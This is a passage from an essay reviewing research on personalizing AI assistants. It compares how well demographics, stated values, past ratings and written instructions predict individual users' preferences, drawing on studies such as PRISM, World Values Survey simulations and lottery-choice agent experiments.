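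In the other test, every person was new to the model, so the ID numbers could not help. The demographic facts barely helped either. Orlikowski and colleagues reanalyzed the first test and found that the gains from demographics came mainly from people with a unique combination of traits. The model had used "Hispanic woman, 40 to 44, college degree" to identify one particular rater. Demographics brought no consistent gain for people with common combinations.

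A system can seem to learn what a group likes while it is recognizing individuals. A developer who tests it only on existing users would miss this. Recognizing individuals is also a privacy problem, because four ordinary facts can be enough to single someone out in a dataset.

The raters all lived in the United States and were judging other people's texts, so groups may differ more in other matters. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics helped more than identification numbers did. The results from Orlikowski and colleagues show only that demographics can be nearly useless for new users.

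### Asking a model to imagine someone

Most developers who use demographics put them in the prompt and rely on what the model already associates with the group, rather than training a model on them. Social scientists have tested this method extensively because they hoped to replace some survey respondents with models, a practice called silicon sampling. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues reported that GPT-3, given the backgrounds of American voters, reproduced the correlations among their political answers. A year later, Bisbee and colleagues found that answers simulated this way varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt.

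*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people. Some participants wrote as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. When the models answered as a non-binary person or someone with impaired vision, their answers were often closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what group members wrote. For example, when GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members.

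Wang and colleagues trace both problems to training. Online text rarely identifies its author, and passages that name a group are often written by people outside it. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which favors typical views over unusual ones. They expected newer models to have the same problems if developers kept training them this way, but they measured models that are now old.

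Chen and colleagues tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, against a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half. On American attitudes, the table gave the person's exact answer 58.9 percent of the time, and the best model only equaled it. On values in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8 percent of the time, and the models were right between 17 and 28 percent of the time.

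The models and the table had the same facts about each person, so a lack of personal information can't explain the difference. The table also had real answers to the question it was predicting, which the designer of an assistant rarely has. Still, the comparison shows that these models were often wrong about the groups, and that asking them to imagine a person lost some of the little information that demographics contain.

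Chen and colleagues also report that the models exaggerated how much groups differ. Political views explained 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers about gender roles, compared with 10 percent in people's answers. For confidence in banks, the figure reached 67 percent for the models, compared with 1.5 percent for people.

Part of this exaggeration may come from the prompt, which asked for one answer from one specific person. If 55 percent of conservatives and 45 percent of liberals agree with a statement, the best guess is that each conservative agrees and each liberal disagrees. A perfectly informed predictor would therefore turn a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap and look like an extreme stereotyper. Asking for probabilities is a fairer test, since a model can then assign 55 percent. When Chen and colleagues did this, the models still gave the true answer a lower probability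 than the table did, so the answer format can't be the whole explanation.

Longer profiles don't necessarily improve predictions. In Wang's study of the European survey, two small models received up to 20 facts about each respondent. With only age, gender and birth year, the models' predicted averages for the 30 countries were unrelated to the real averages. Adding the country's name raised the typical correlation to 0.52, and nothing else produced a consistent gain. Adding income information even made predictions for income questions worse.

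Within a country, the models' answers had almost no relation to those of the individuals they were imitating. The typical correlation was below 0.03, compared with 0.21 for the simple statistical prediction from five facts. Wang considers whether relying on the country could be sensible, since it may be the most informative fact in the profile. That might have been a reasonable explanation if extra facts had left accuracy unchanged, but they lowered it, and a system that weighs its evidence well should not get worse when it receives more. Part of the failure occurred because the models misinterpreted the answer scales. When the prompt explained what the ends of the scale meant, the correlation on a subset of questions rose from 0.010 to 0.079. Larger models may interpret both scales and profiles better.

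### Is a typical answer a stereotype?

*Alignment by Stereotyping* found that demographic profiles brought most models' answers closer to the group average, and it treats this as a loss of individuality. The researchers sampled 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and chose 55 questions, five from each of 11 subjects. Seven models answered the questions once without information about the respondent and once with a profile listing age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.

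The paper scores accuracy by correlating each person's 55 answers with the model's 55 answers and averaging the correlations over people. The profile raised GPT-5.1's score only from 0.584 to 0.613. The score was high even without the profile, which is a reason to be cautious about the measure. A model can do well on it by knowing which questions tend to get high numbers from everyone, without distinguishing one person from another. Peng and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier study of digital twins, which reported much higher correlations because it compared answers across questions.

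To measure individuality, the paper defines a demographic group's center as its median answer to each question. It counts a person as homogenized if the model's answers are closer to that center than the person's own answers are. When given profiles, GPT-5.1 homogenized 80.8 percent of people, and the highest rate among the seven models was 83.2 percent. As a human baseline, the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of another person from the same group, who was closer to the center than the first person about half the time.

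They also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate. For five models, the real labels produced more homogenization than nearly all the shuffled ones. This is good evidence that the models were responding to the demographic facts, but it doesn't show whether they responded badly.

A predictor that knows only someone's group should answer near the group's center. If it gave the median answer to every question, it would be closer to the center than anyone who was not perfectly typical, so it would homogenize nearly 100 percent of people. In the earlier example, guessing the average for Ruth's age has an expected squared error of 90. Imitating a randomly chosen person of her age would meet the 50 percent baseline but double that error to 180, because both Ruth and the other person differ from the average. Ignoring her age and guessing the overall average would give an error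 of only 100.

An 80.8 percent rate could therefore come from sensible use of limited information. GPT-5.1 also slightly understated the differences between groups, at about 95 percent of their real size. Five other models exaggerated them by between 3 and 77 percent, which an accurate picture of the groups would not explain. The smaller Qwen model failed most clearly, since the profile reduced its accuracy from 0.599 to 0.550 and it still homogenized 69.4 percent of people.

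*Alignment by Stereotyping* then replaced the profiles with conversations about careers or investments. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate fell to 32.4 percent, and the paper concludes that conversation preserves individuality better than a list of traits. But although the model's answers became more distinctive, their accuracy fell to 0.539 with the career conversations and 0.574 with the investment ones, which is lower than with no information at all. Another model had written these conversations from the demographic profiles, so they contained little real evidence about what the person valued.

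The researchers repeated the test with 80 real conversations from PRISM. In three of the four models, answers again moved away from the group's center, but the test measured only that distance, not whether they had moved toward the person. Only movement toward the person matters for an assistant, because Ruth gains nothing from being treated as unusual in ways she isn't.

A system is more clearly stereotyping when it has evidence about the person and gives it too little weight. In the paper's small test of this, homogenization rose from 81.4 to 93.3 percent when GPT-5.1 received statements about the person's own values along with the profile. The increase is hard to interpret because the statements may also have made the predictions more accurate, and the test did not measure accuracy. A better test would give a model increasing numbers of a person's real answers and check whether the group's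 influence shrinks as fast as it should under the weighting formula.

### Serving a user or forecasting a country

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares three of the reasons a prompt might mention someone's country, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of language and country. In the personalization version, the user says where she is from. In the persona version, the model has to answer as if it came from that country, and in the forecasting version, it has to predict how someone from there would answer.

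The study scores each answer by its distance from the spread of real answers in the country, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much closer the prompt brought each model than its ordinary answer in English:

| Model | Personalization | Persona | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
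| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Three of the models were most accurate when asked to forecast. GPT-5.4 evidently had more information about national opinion than it used when a user only mentioned her country. The models did best on religion and worst on trust in institutions and democracy. They improved more for Jordan, Egypt and India than for Britain, Canada and the United States. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models capture large, familiar differences between countries better than small ones.

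The small effect of personalization is a failure if the goal is for an assistant to follow national norms. But the score compares a model's answers with a whole country's, so a model can score well without knowing anything about the user. Someone who mentions that she is from Jordan while asking for advice may not want the typical Jordanian view of religion. Wedgwood and colleagues decline to say that a higher score is better.

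### People who are unlike their group

Guessing the group average produces larger errors for people who are further from it. If Ruth's taste for formality is 20 points below the average for her age, the assistant's first guess will be 20 points off, while its guess for a typical 68-year-old will be nearly perfect. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated answers. Results were best for people with common patterns of answers and for questions on which people mostly agree, and they worsened as answer patterns became less common or agreement decreased.

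In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) looked for the people whom simulations miss. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measured how far each real person was from the nearest simulated one. They took the distance that 95 percent of people fall within and divided it by the same figure calculated with another sample of real people in place of the simulated ones. A score of 1 means the simulated people cover the real ones as well as another sample of real people would.

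On the American part of the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where lower is better. A generator that drew each answer separately from the real totals scored 1.16, and one that also copied how pairs of answers go together scored 1.04. Both generators covered unusual people better than the models did, but they had access to the real answers, so Kumagae and Kaneko use them as reference points rather than rivals. A simulation can match the total for every question and still include nobody with a combination of answers like Ruth's.

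### The ethics of treating people as members of a group

Personalizing by group average can be objectionable even when the average is accurate. Someone who keeps getting simpler explanations because she is 68 may feel insulted even if most people her age prefer them, and she may never learn that other users get something different. If she then adapts to what she gets, her later behavior will seem to confirm the guess. Wang and colleagues add that prompting a model with an identity treats that identity as what explains a person. In their test, GPT-4 opened with "Hey girl!" when it spoke as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when it spoke as a White man. They found that prompts built on other details, such as hobbies, produced at least as much variety without using sensitive traits.

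Consent is another problem. Ruth may have typed in her age to get a discount, without agreeing that it should affect the advice she receives. A system can also guess age, religion or health from what people ask, even if they never state them. Suppose an assistant infers from several questions about recipes that a user is Muslim. It may change its answers for no reason if it is wrong, and if it is right, it now holds a fact that the user may have had good reason to keep private, especially if she shares the device. Participants in PRISM-X seem to have shared this concern, since they rated personalization from inferred data as less acceptable than personalization from what people deliberately say.

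Wang and colleagues cite a philosophical objection from Geddes, who warns that once prediction is easy, letting people decide for themselves will seem inefficient. An assistant that guesses a user's preference instead of asking saves her some effort but also takes a small decision away from her.

But a system that ignores groups can also treat people badly. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. For example, military conscription in the United States applies only to men, so an accurate answer about it depends on who is asking. Calling a Muslim person a terrorist may also do more harm than calling a girl one, because of the stereotype about Muslims. The researchers tested ten models on 16,000 questions of this kind and found that existing methods for reducing bias can make performance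 worse.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often detect the relevant difference between groups but fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone alike. Having models identify which group differences mattered before deciding improved results across four benchmarks and ten models, so the fallback is probably a default that prompting can change.

These examples differ from guesses about taste. If a pension rule applies to everyone over 65, there is no variation within that group in whether it applies, so an assistant should use Ruth's age to tell her about the rule. But that is no reason to assume she wants a formal tone.

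Disability and language lie between these cases, because a need may be common in a group without being universal. The share of variance explained by group membership is a poor guide here because it averages over all users. Suppose 1 percent of users are blind, and on a 100-point measure of how much people want images described in words, they average 20 points more than everyone else. This difference adds only 0.01 × 0.99 × 20², or about 4 units, to the total variance. If the total is 100, blindness explains about 4 percent of it, but ignoring blindness would make the typical error for blind users at least twice the usual size.

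The system can often respond to a need directly, such as by answering in the language the user writes in without guessing her nationality, or by describing images for anyone who turns on a screen reader. This also works for sighted people who want descriptions and blind people who don't. But asking everyone to state every need can miss some needs, because people can't request a feature they don't know exists. A visible default that the user can change is a reasonable compromise when the need is common in the group and a wrong guess does little harm.

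Group membership also matters when a company tests its model. A pooled model trained mostly on young Americans' ratings may serve older people or people in other countries worse, and an average over all users could hide that. To check, the company has to know which users belong to which group, as Wang and colleagues' argument against ignoring differences would suggest. But it can learn this from volunteers who agree to report their demographics for the test, so the assistant itself does not need to know anyone's age.

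## Prediction studies: stated values compared with past ratings

Ruth's assistant can infer little about her tastes from knowing that she is 68. It could instead use what she has said about herself or how she has rated earlier answers. Researchers usually compare such signals by hiding some of a person's answers or choices and checking how well each signal predicts them. This method again favors whichever signal most resembles the hidden answers or choices.

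### Predicting survey answers from other survey answers

An early test used some of a person's stated values to predict others. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) turned the World Values Survey into a dataset called IndieValueCatalog, which rewrites about 93,000 people's answers to 253 questions as statements such as "I don't believe in life after death." For 800 of these people, models read up to 200 of each person's statements and then guessed that person's position on 39 other questions.

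When the answers were grouped into broad positions, GPT-4o guessed correctly 54.8 percent of the time with no information about the person, 60.3 percent with demographics, 60.6 percent with 50 statements and 63.5 percent with 200. Always picking the most common answer in the survey, which uses no information about the individual, was right 65.0 percent of the time.

The statements contained more information than GPT-4o extracted from them. Jiang and colleagues also predicted each person's answers by majority vote among the survey respondents whose other answers were most similar. This method was right 73.7 percent of the time, and a small model trained on the survey did about as well. A person's stated values do help predict her other stated values, at least when the method uses real answers to determine which values tend to go together.

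GPT-4o is now an old model, and some later studies trained a model to make the predictions instead of only prompting one. Some also used ratings of AI answers or choices between texts instead of survey answers.

### How value profiles work

Sorensen and colleagues studied inferred value profiles, which are short texts that a language model writes about a person's values. They split each person's ratings into two parts. One model, the encoder, read the first part and wrote the profile. A second model, the decoder, read the profile and a new question, and gave a probability for each rating the person might choose. Sorensen and colleagues trained the decoder on half of the people and tested it on the other half, using the ratings the encoder had not seen.

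Sorensen and colleagues did not train the encoder. Training both models together might have produced a private code that predicted ratings well but meant nothing to a reader. To check that the predictions relied on the profiles' ordinary meaning, they showed another model two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match them. It matched them correctly 80 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

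They scored each prediction by its loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the person's real answer. A confident wrong prediction has a high loss. The value of a signal is then

usable information = average loss without the signal − average loss with it

Suppose a decoder given no information about Ruth assigns a 50 percent probability to the rating she chose, and one given her profile assigns 60 percent. Their losses are 0.69 and 0.51, so the profile supplied 0.18 units of usable information. Sorensen and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each signal, including one with no information about the person. That decoder is a pooled model, so a signal's score measures only how much it improves on predictions based on people in general.

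The results for the three large datasets with demographic data were:

| What people judged | Demographics | Inferred profile | Past ratings | Share of the information in past ratings that the profile kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Whether comments were hateful | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| Whether chatbot conversations were toxic | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |

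Past ratings were the most informative signal each time. Inferred profiles kept more than 70 percent of that information, including in a fourth large dataset, whose "raters" were abstract values and duties rather than people. Demographics were the least informative signal except on political questions. For hateful comments, a single past rating (0.016) was more informative than 18 facts about the person combined.

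The political exception comes mostly from self-described ideology, which contributed 0.091 units on its own, and party, which contributed 0.069. Sex, race, income and region each contributed 0.004 or less. Someone who calls herself conservative is reporting her views as much as her membership of a group, so this result could be almost equally good evidence for stated values. For these questions, the full set of demographics was as useful for prediction as somewhere between 8 and 16 of a person's past answers.

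Past ratings ranked above profiles, but this doesn't show that behavior predicts better than stated values. The profiles came entirely from the ratings, so they had little chance of beating them, and nobody in the study described their own values for the purpose. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could write their own profiles, but they did not test this. Their results do show that a page of plain text, which Ruth could read and correct, can hold most of what a model can use from her ratings.

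The quality of the profile depends on the model that writes it. The figures in the table are based on profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. When two smaller models wrote the profiles for the toxicity data, the decoder's predictions were worse than with no profile, so a guess about someone's values can mislead a system, as a stereotype can.

### What PRISM recorded

PRISM is the best-known dataset with both stated values and ratings of AI assistants from the same people. Its participants were online workers, recruited to cover many countries and backgrounds. They first completed a survey in which they described themselves and what they wanted from an AI, and scored the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity from 0 to 100.

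Participants then held about six conversations each, some on any subject they chose, some about their values, and some about a controversial topic. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants judged how well their favorite opening answer did on the same qualities, said how much each quality had mattered in their choice, and wrote comments.

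The answers in PRISM came from late-2023 models and had a median length of just 57 words. A length limit cut off about one in eight mid-sentence. The strong preference for longer answers in PRISM may therefore be weak evidence about whether people want a current assistant to write 800 words instead of 400.

In their October 2026 reanalysis, Chen and colleagues used 29,347 ratings by 1,396 participants, along with the importance participants said they placed on seven qualities. Participants tended to call every quality important, with helpfulness averaging 89.6 out of 100 and factuality 88.7. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted each person's own average to see which qualities that person put ahead of others.

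### When stated priorities match ratings

Suppose Ruth says factuality is her top priority. If her ratings match what she says, she should reward factual answers more than other people do. To test that, a researcher has to measure how factual each answer is.

Chen and colleagues first measured each quality by a feature of the text. They counted numbers and capitalized words for factuality and phrases of caution for safety, and they measured the variety of the vocabulary for creativity. On these measures, people who said they valued a quality more did not reward it noticeably more in their ratings. The average effect across the seven qualities was 0.08 rating points, which could easily be due to chance.

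They then measured the same qualities by averaging how factual, safe or creative other participants had found each of the 21 models' answers. This time, people who put a quality first gave higher ratings to answers from models that others saw as strong on it, with an average effect of 0.93 points.

The match was at least partly about the particular quality people had named. Chen and colleagues tested whether some models were simply better and people with clear priorities noticed. When they paired each priority with the models' reputation for a different quality, such as a priority for safety with a reputation for creativity, the effect disappeared, averaging −0.06. The effect remained, at 0.29, when they instead removed each model's general reputation for quality.

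The most likely reason for the difference is that the text features were poor measures. An answer full of numbers and names can be wrong, and participants' judgments of factuality had almost no relationship to how many an answer contained. Their judgments were more closely related to length, since people saw longer answers as more factual. Someone who asks for factual answers is describing an impression formed from many cues, which a count of capital letters doesn't capture. The perception measure also contained less noise because it averaged many people's judgments.

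This result changes how we should read some claims of a gap between stated and revealed preferences. A researcher who used only the text features would have concluded that people don't know what they want. The same people look more self-aware once we also measure what they were talking about. Still, 0.93 points is small on a 100-point scale. It shows that the priorities were meaningful, but it doesn't show that an assistant could do much with them.

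Similarly, people who said that creativity had mattered in a particular choice usually also rated the chosen answer as creative, but their reasons had little relationship to any measured feature of the text. Participants gave their reasons and these ratings together after the conversation, so some may have adjusted one to fit the other.

### Why requests about length did better

Unlike relative priorities, plain requests about length helped predict how much a person's ratings favored length. This held even when Chen and colleagues used only requests from conversations that came before those ratings.

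Researchers can measure length with a word count, which is close to what people mean when they make a request about length, so nobody has to work out which cues make an answer seem "concise enough." People also wrote these comments after reading real answers, when they knew what a long or short one was like. They had filled out the survey, which was about an AI in general, before seeing those answers.

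But most participants never asked for shorter or longer answers, or asked too indirectly for the coding rules to catch. The rules found that 7 percent asked for shorter answers at least once and 24 percent asked for longer ones. An assistant that waits for complaints will therefore learn the length preferences of only a minority of its users. It could ask everyone directly, but PRISM can't show whether their answers would be as accurate as unprompted requests.

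### How much personal information improved predictions

A signal can have a real relationship to ratings and still be of little practical use. Chen and colleagues therefore hid whole conversations and tried to predict which of two answers the participant had rated higher. A pooled model, using only features of the answers and the models that wrote them, was right 65.8 percent of the time. They then added one kind of information at a time:

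| Addition to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Written feedback from other conversations, such as requests about length | +0.13 |
| Which models the person had rated highly before | +0.13 |
| The person's own description of what she wants from an AI | +0.06 |
| Stated priorities, with qualities measured by others' perceptions | +0.02 |
| How her past ratings had rewarded each text feature | −0.02 |
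| Stated priorities, with qualities measured by text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| A more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Using the best personal signals led to correct predictions for about 13 more pairs in every 10,000, while using a better model of what everyone likes led to 111 more. Demographics and experience made predictions worse, presumably because the model learned patterns from some participants that did not hold for others.

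Chen and colleagues ran six versions of a planned comparison between watching people and asking them, and neither approach did clearly better. Only one version showed a reliable difference. It favored past ratings of models over stated priorities, mainly because priorities linked to text features lowered accuracy. Written feedback was the only signal that produced a reliable gain, and that gain might not hold up after correcting for the number of signals tested.

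### Why real differences were so hard to use

People want different things, even though the gains are small. Chen and colleagues estimated how much the reward for length varies from person to person and found clear, stable differences. The average reward was 0.23 in their units, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If these rewards follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal.

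That person is hard to identify, because with about six conversations per participant, the estimate of each person's taste was mostly noise. When Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into two halves and estimated her taste for length from each half, the two estimates were almost uncorrelated (about 0.02). They then simulated people whose tastes did differ by the estimated amount, and the expected correlation was still only about 0.04.

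The earlier formula for weighting a person's record against her group's average can estimate how many rated conversations Ruth would need. If estimates from about three conversations correlate at 0.04, she would need roughly 60 to 70 before her own record should count as much as the average user's taste. A more efficient method would need fewer, but clearly more than six.

How much participants favored longer answers varied as much between one person's conversations as it did between people. The preference was stronger when the opening message was long and when the subject was controversial. If Ruth rates a long answer about pensions highly, that is weak evidence that she wants a long answer about train times.

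A single clear request can avoid this problem because it summarizes many occasions. Ruth has read hundreds of answers and can state a general conclusion that the assistant would otherwise have to infer from noisy scores. Her summary may be wrong, but the assistant has it from the first day. PRISM-X also found that learning from an individual's ratings added little to a pooled model.

### Sixty readers and a hundred choices each

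For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected far longer records from far fewer people. They hired 60 readers and asked them how much they read, why they read, which genres they liked, and how much they valued qualities such as rich language or a surprising plot. Each reader then saw 100 pairs of short passages and chose one from each pair. The passages came from old novels, modern fiction, poems, amateur stories and AI models.

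Readers often disagreed. Their score on a standard measure of agreement was 0.14, which means that two readers picked the same passage roughly 57 percent of the time. There was therefore plenty of personal taste, or noise, to explain. Chung and colleagues tried many ways of predicting a reader's hidden choices, including these:

| Information about the reader | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of her own choices | Fine-tuned language model | 75.8% |
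| 90 of her own choices | Simple statistical model | about 62% |
| 90 of her own choices, summarized as a profile | Prompted language model | 61.4% |
| 5 of her own choices | Prompted language model | about 56% |
| Her survey answers and demographics | Prompted language model | 61.4% |
| Her survey answers and demographics | Model trained to predict her tastes from them | 62.4% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences had limited use. The gap between 75.8 percent and the low sixties seems to support them, but the 75.8 percent is probably too high. They trained the fine-tuned model for ten rounds, tested it on ten hidden choices at a time, and kept the round that did best on the hidden choices. If they picked the round separately for each batch of ten, a model that guessed at random in every round would still average about 74 percent. The real rounds were not independent guesses,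 so the inflation is smaller than that example implies, but the published figure doesn't show how much smaller.

The other rows allow a fairer comparison. The simple statistical model's best round was not chosen this way, and with 90 real choices it was about as accurate as the prompted model was with the survey answers. For the prompted model, the survey was as useful as a profile written from 90 choices and more useful than five choices. When Chung and colleagues added five example choices to the survey answers, accuracy fell slightly.

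On these figures, a survey that takes a few minutes predicted choices about as well as a record that took hours to collect. This is a good result for stated preferences, because testing predictions against choices favors a record of past choices. However, the survey-based predictions also used demographics, and Chung and colleagues did not test how much the survey answers and the demographics each contributed.

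It is also unclear how much either signal improved on knowing what readers like in general. A model with no information about the readers predicted the majority choice among three of them about 68 percent of the time. Since individuals often differ from the majority, a rough calculation suggests that the same predictions would match a single reader's choices about 60 percent of the time. If so, most of the accuracy in the low sixties came from general taste. For example, nearly all the readers preferred AI-written passages to human ones more than half the time, and a model could use that without knowing anything about the individual.

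### Writing answers to fit a questionnaire

A system can also use a person's stated values directly, without trying to predict her choices. Poole and Jahanbakhsh start from a questionnaire value profile based on Schwartz's 19 values, and select the values that matter for each question. Suppose Ruth asks whether she should move closer to her daughter. The selection might work like this:

| Value | Ruth's priority, relative to her average | Relevance to the question | Product |
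|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for people close to her | +0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Personal security | +1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Freedom to decide for herself | +0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Pleasure | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tradition | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.35 |

The model would emphasize care and security and play down tradition. The prompt leaves out pleasure, Ruth's second-highest priority, because it isn't relevant to this question.

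To test the method, Poole and Jahanbakhsh generated 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict. They took 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and had a model write advice for people with those profiles. Another model then rated how strongly each answer expressed each relevant value, and they calculated how closely the order of those ratings followed the person's own priorities:

| What the model received | Match with the questionnaire (1 is perfect) |
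|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 |
| Demographics | 0.133 |
| All 19 values, with their priorities | 0.292 |
| Only the selected values | 0.372 |
| The selected values, plus fine-tuning for each of them | 0.522 |

The most useful comparison is between the full profile and the selected values. Both prompts draw on the same questionnaire, but the shorter one, with only the selected values, did better, so a system given a person's values also needs to identify which of them a question involves. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found the same ranking with another company's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but did not test fine-tuning on it.

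Because the questionnaire was also the standard for scoring, these scores don't show whether the people behind the profiles would have approved of the advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately didn't measure approval, because it depends on other qualities of an answer as well as the match in values. They also warn that people are likely to find advice more persuasive when it appeals to their values, which would make their immediate approval a risky measure too. Ruth might like the advice to move because it mentions care, and overlook a weak argument.

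Other readers barely noticed the personalization. In a separate check, 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed particular values on a scale from 1 to 6. Adding the selected values to the prompt raised the ratings for those values from 4.44 to 4.62. The increase was unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much less impressive than the automatic score's rise from 0.131 to 0.372. This check did not cover the fine-tuned version, which may express the values more strongly.

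With this method, models were worst at expressing the priorities of people who care most about power, status and achievement, and best at expressing those of people who care most about helping and tolerating others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that training has made the models prosocial and cautious by default. A company that personalizes its AI to stated values may therefore follow them less closely for users whose values differ from the model's defaults.

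### Why the results seem to conflict

Depending on the study, information about a person improved predictions a great deal or hardly at all. Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare what each study predicted, how much it knew about the person, and how well it could do without that knowledge:

| Study | What it predicted | Information about the person | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
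|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Answers to a values survey | 200 other answers | 65.0% | 73.7% |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Answers to political questions | Up to 32 other answers | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Whether she finds a comment hateful | Up to 32 other ratings | 70.5% | 76.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Which AI answer she rates higher | Feedback from about five other conversations | 65.8% | 65.9% |

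The tasks differ in how well one judgment predicts another. Political opinions tend to go together, so a few answers can place someone on the left or right and predict many of their other answers. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into two groups by their inferred profiles, one group was mostly liberal and the other almost entirely conservative, and the grouping kept 56 percent of the usable information about political opinions. For toxic conversations, two groups kept 60 percent. Those groups differed mainly in how sensitive people were to offensive language, and a more detailed grouping put people of different ages, genders and nationalities together.

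A person's ratings of AI answers in one conversation are little help in predicting their ratings in another. One conversation may be about a recipe and the next about abortion, and the answers also differ in length, accuracy, tone and much else.

The length of the history also matters, but a longer one does not always improve predictions. Predictions of political opinions improved steadily as Sorensen and colleagues increased the number of past answers from 1 to 32. In PRISM, accuracy did not clearly rise with the number of earlier conversations, perhaps because even the longest histories were too short. A long history also helps only if the method can learn from it, and GPT-4o had trouble doing so with 200 statements.

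The same signal can look valuable or worthless depending on the baseline. Adding 200 statements improved accuracy by almost nine points over GPT-4o's own guesses, but the result was still a point and a half less accurate than predicting the most common answer. A company that reports a large gain from personalization may only have started with a poor model of what most people want. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring every signal's gain over the same pooled model, which is one reason their gains are so small.

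Noise in people's judgments also limits how well any signal can predict them, as the repeated choices between life stories showed. Chen and colleagues had no repeated ratings of the same answers, so we can't tell how many of the remaining errors reflect personal tastes that a better system could learn, and how many reflect inconsistent scoring by the participants.

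## Controlled experiments with AI agents and assistants

Most of the prediction studies used existing answers and ratings. Other researchers have given people their own agent or assistant and measured how well it did. Ellis and Huang describe a traveler who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book one with an extremely long layover, which she never thought to rule out. Her past bookings might have shown how much she would pay to avoid a long wait.

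### Thirteen choices or a few lines of instructions

In early 2026, Ellis and Huang had American adults choose between two lotteries 13 times. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute on this and could look back at their own choices. One copy of the model Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's 13 choices, another received only her instructions, and both predicted what she would pick from 13 new pairs. Her bonus could depend on a lottery that one of the agents had picked, so she had a reason to write clearly. The results cover 267 people:

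| What the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of her easy choices | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two of a participant's harder choices helped the agent as much as everything she had written. Easy choices helped less, probably because most people make them the same way. A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices reached 75 percent, so Claude used them about as well as that model did.

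The advantage of choices over instructions was statistically clear but small. Out of 13 new pairs, the agent with the choices got about 9.6 right, the one with the instructions 9.2, and the one with no information 8.5. The instructions brought two thirds of the improvement that the choices did, a good result for stated preferences given that the agents were tested on other lottery choices.

Lotteries involve little temptation and little pressure to sound respectable, so a person's later choices are a more reasonable standard here than they would be for social media use. For the same reason, we can't use the result to decide which signal to trust when someone keeps doing what she wishes she didn't. Ellis and Huang leave such cases to later work and note that the person's true preferences may be unclear in them.

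### Why the instructions fell short

Since the instructions Claude wrote did almost as well as the choices themselves, Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. But participants wrote only 239 characters (about 40 words) on average, while Claude wrote 1,546, so some people may have made little effort. Models also don't always write better instructions than people. When GPT-5.4 wrote the instructions and made the predictions, it was right 71 percent of the time, no better than with the participants' own words.

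The study used six of the 13 pairs to test for inconsistencies like the one in Allais's lottery problem. A participant could show at most four of these inconsistencies. Each one lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. The two agents were about equally accurate for participants who showed none.

Ellis and Huang suggest that people with these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Their instructions may instead describe how they think they ought to choose. Suppose a participant writes "take the higher average" but accepts a lower average to get a certain payoff whenever she can. By this measure, her instruction is a bad guide. But when other researchers showed people such conflicts, some changed their choices and others kept them. For those who would change, the instruction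 may be closer to what they endorse. Researchers could test this by showing participants the cases where the two agents disagree and asking which pick they want to keep.

People can also know exactly what they want and still instruct an agent badly. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had participants write a playbook for an agent that would bargain over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more when their agents won a larger share, and they could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their playbooks.

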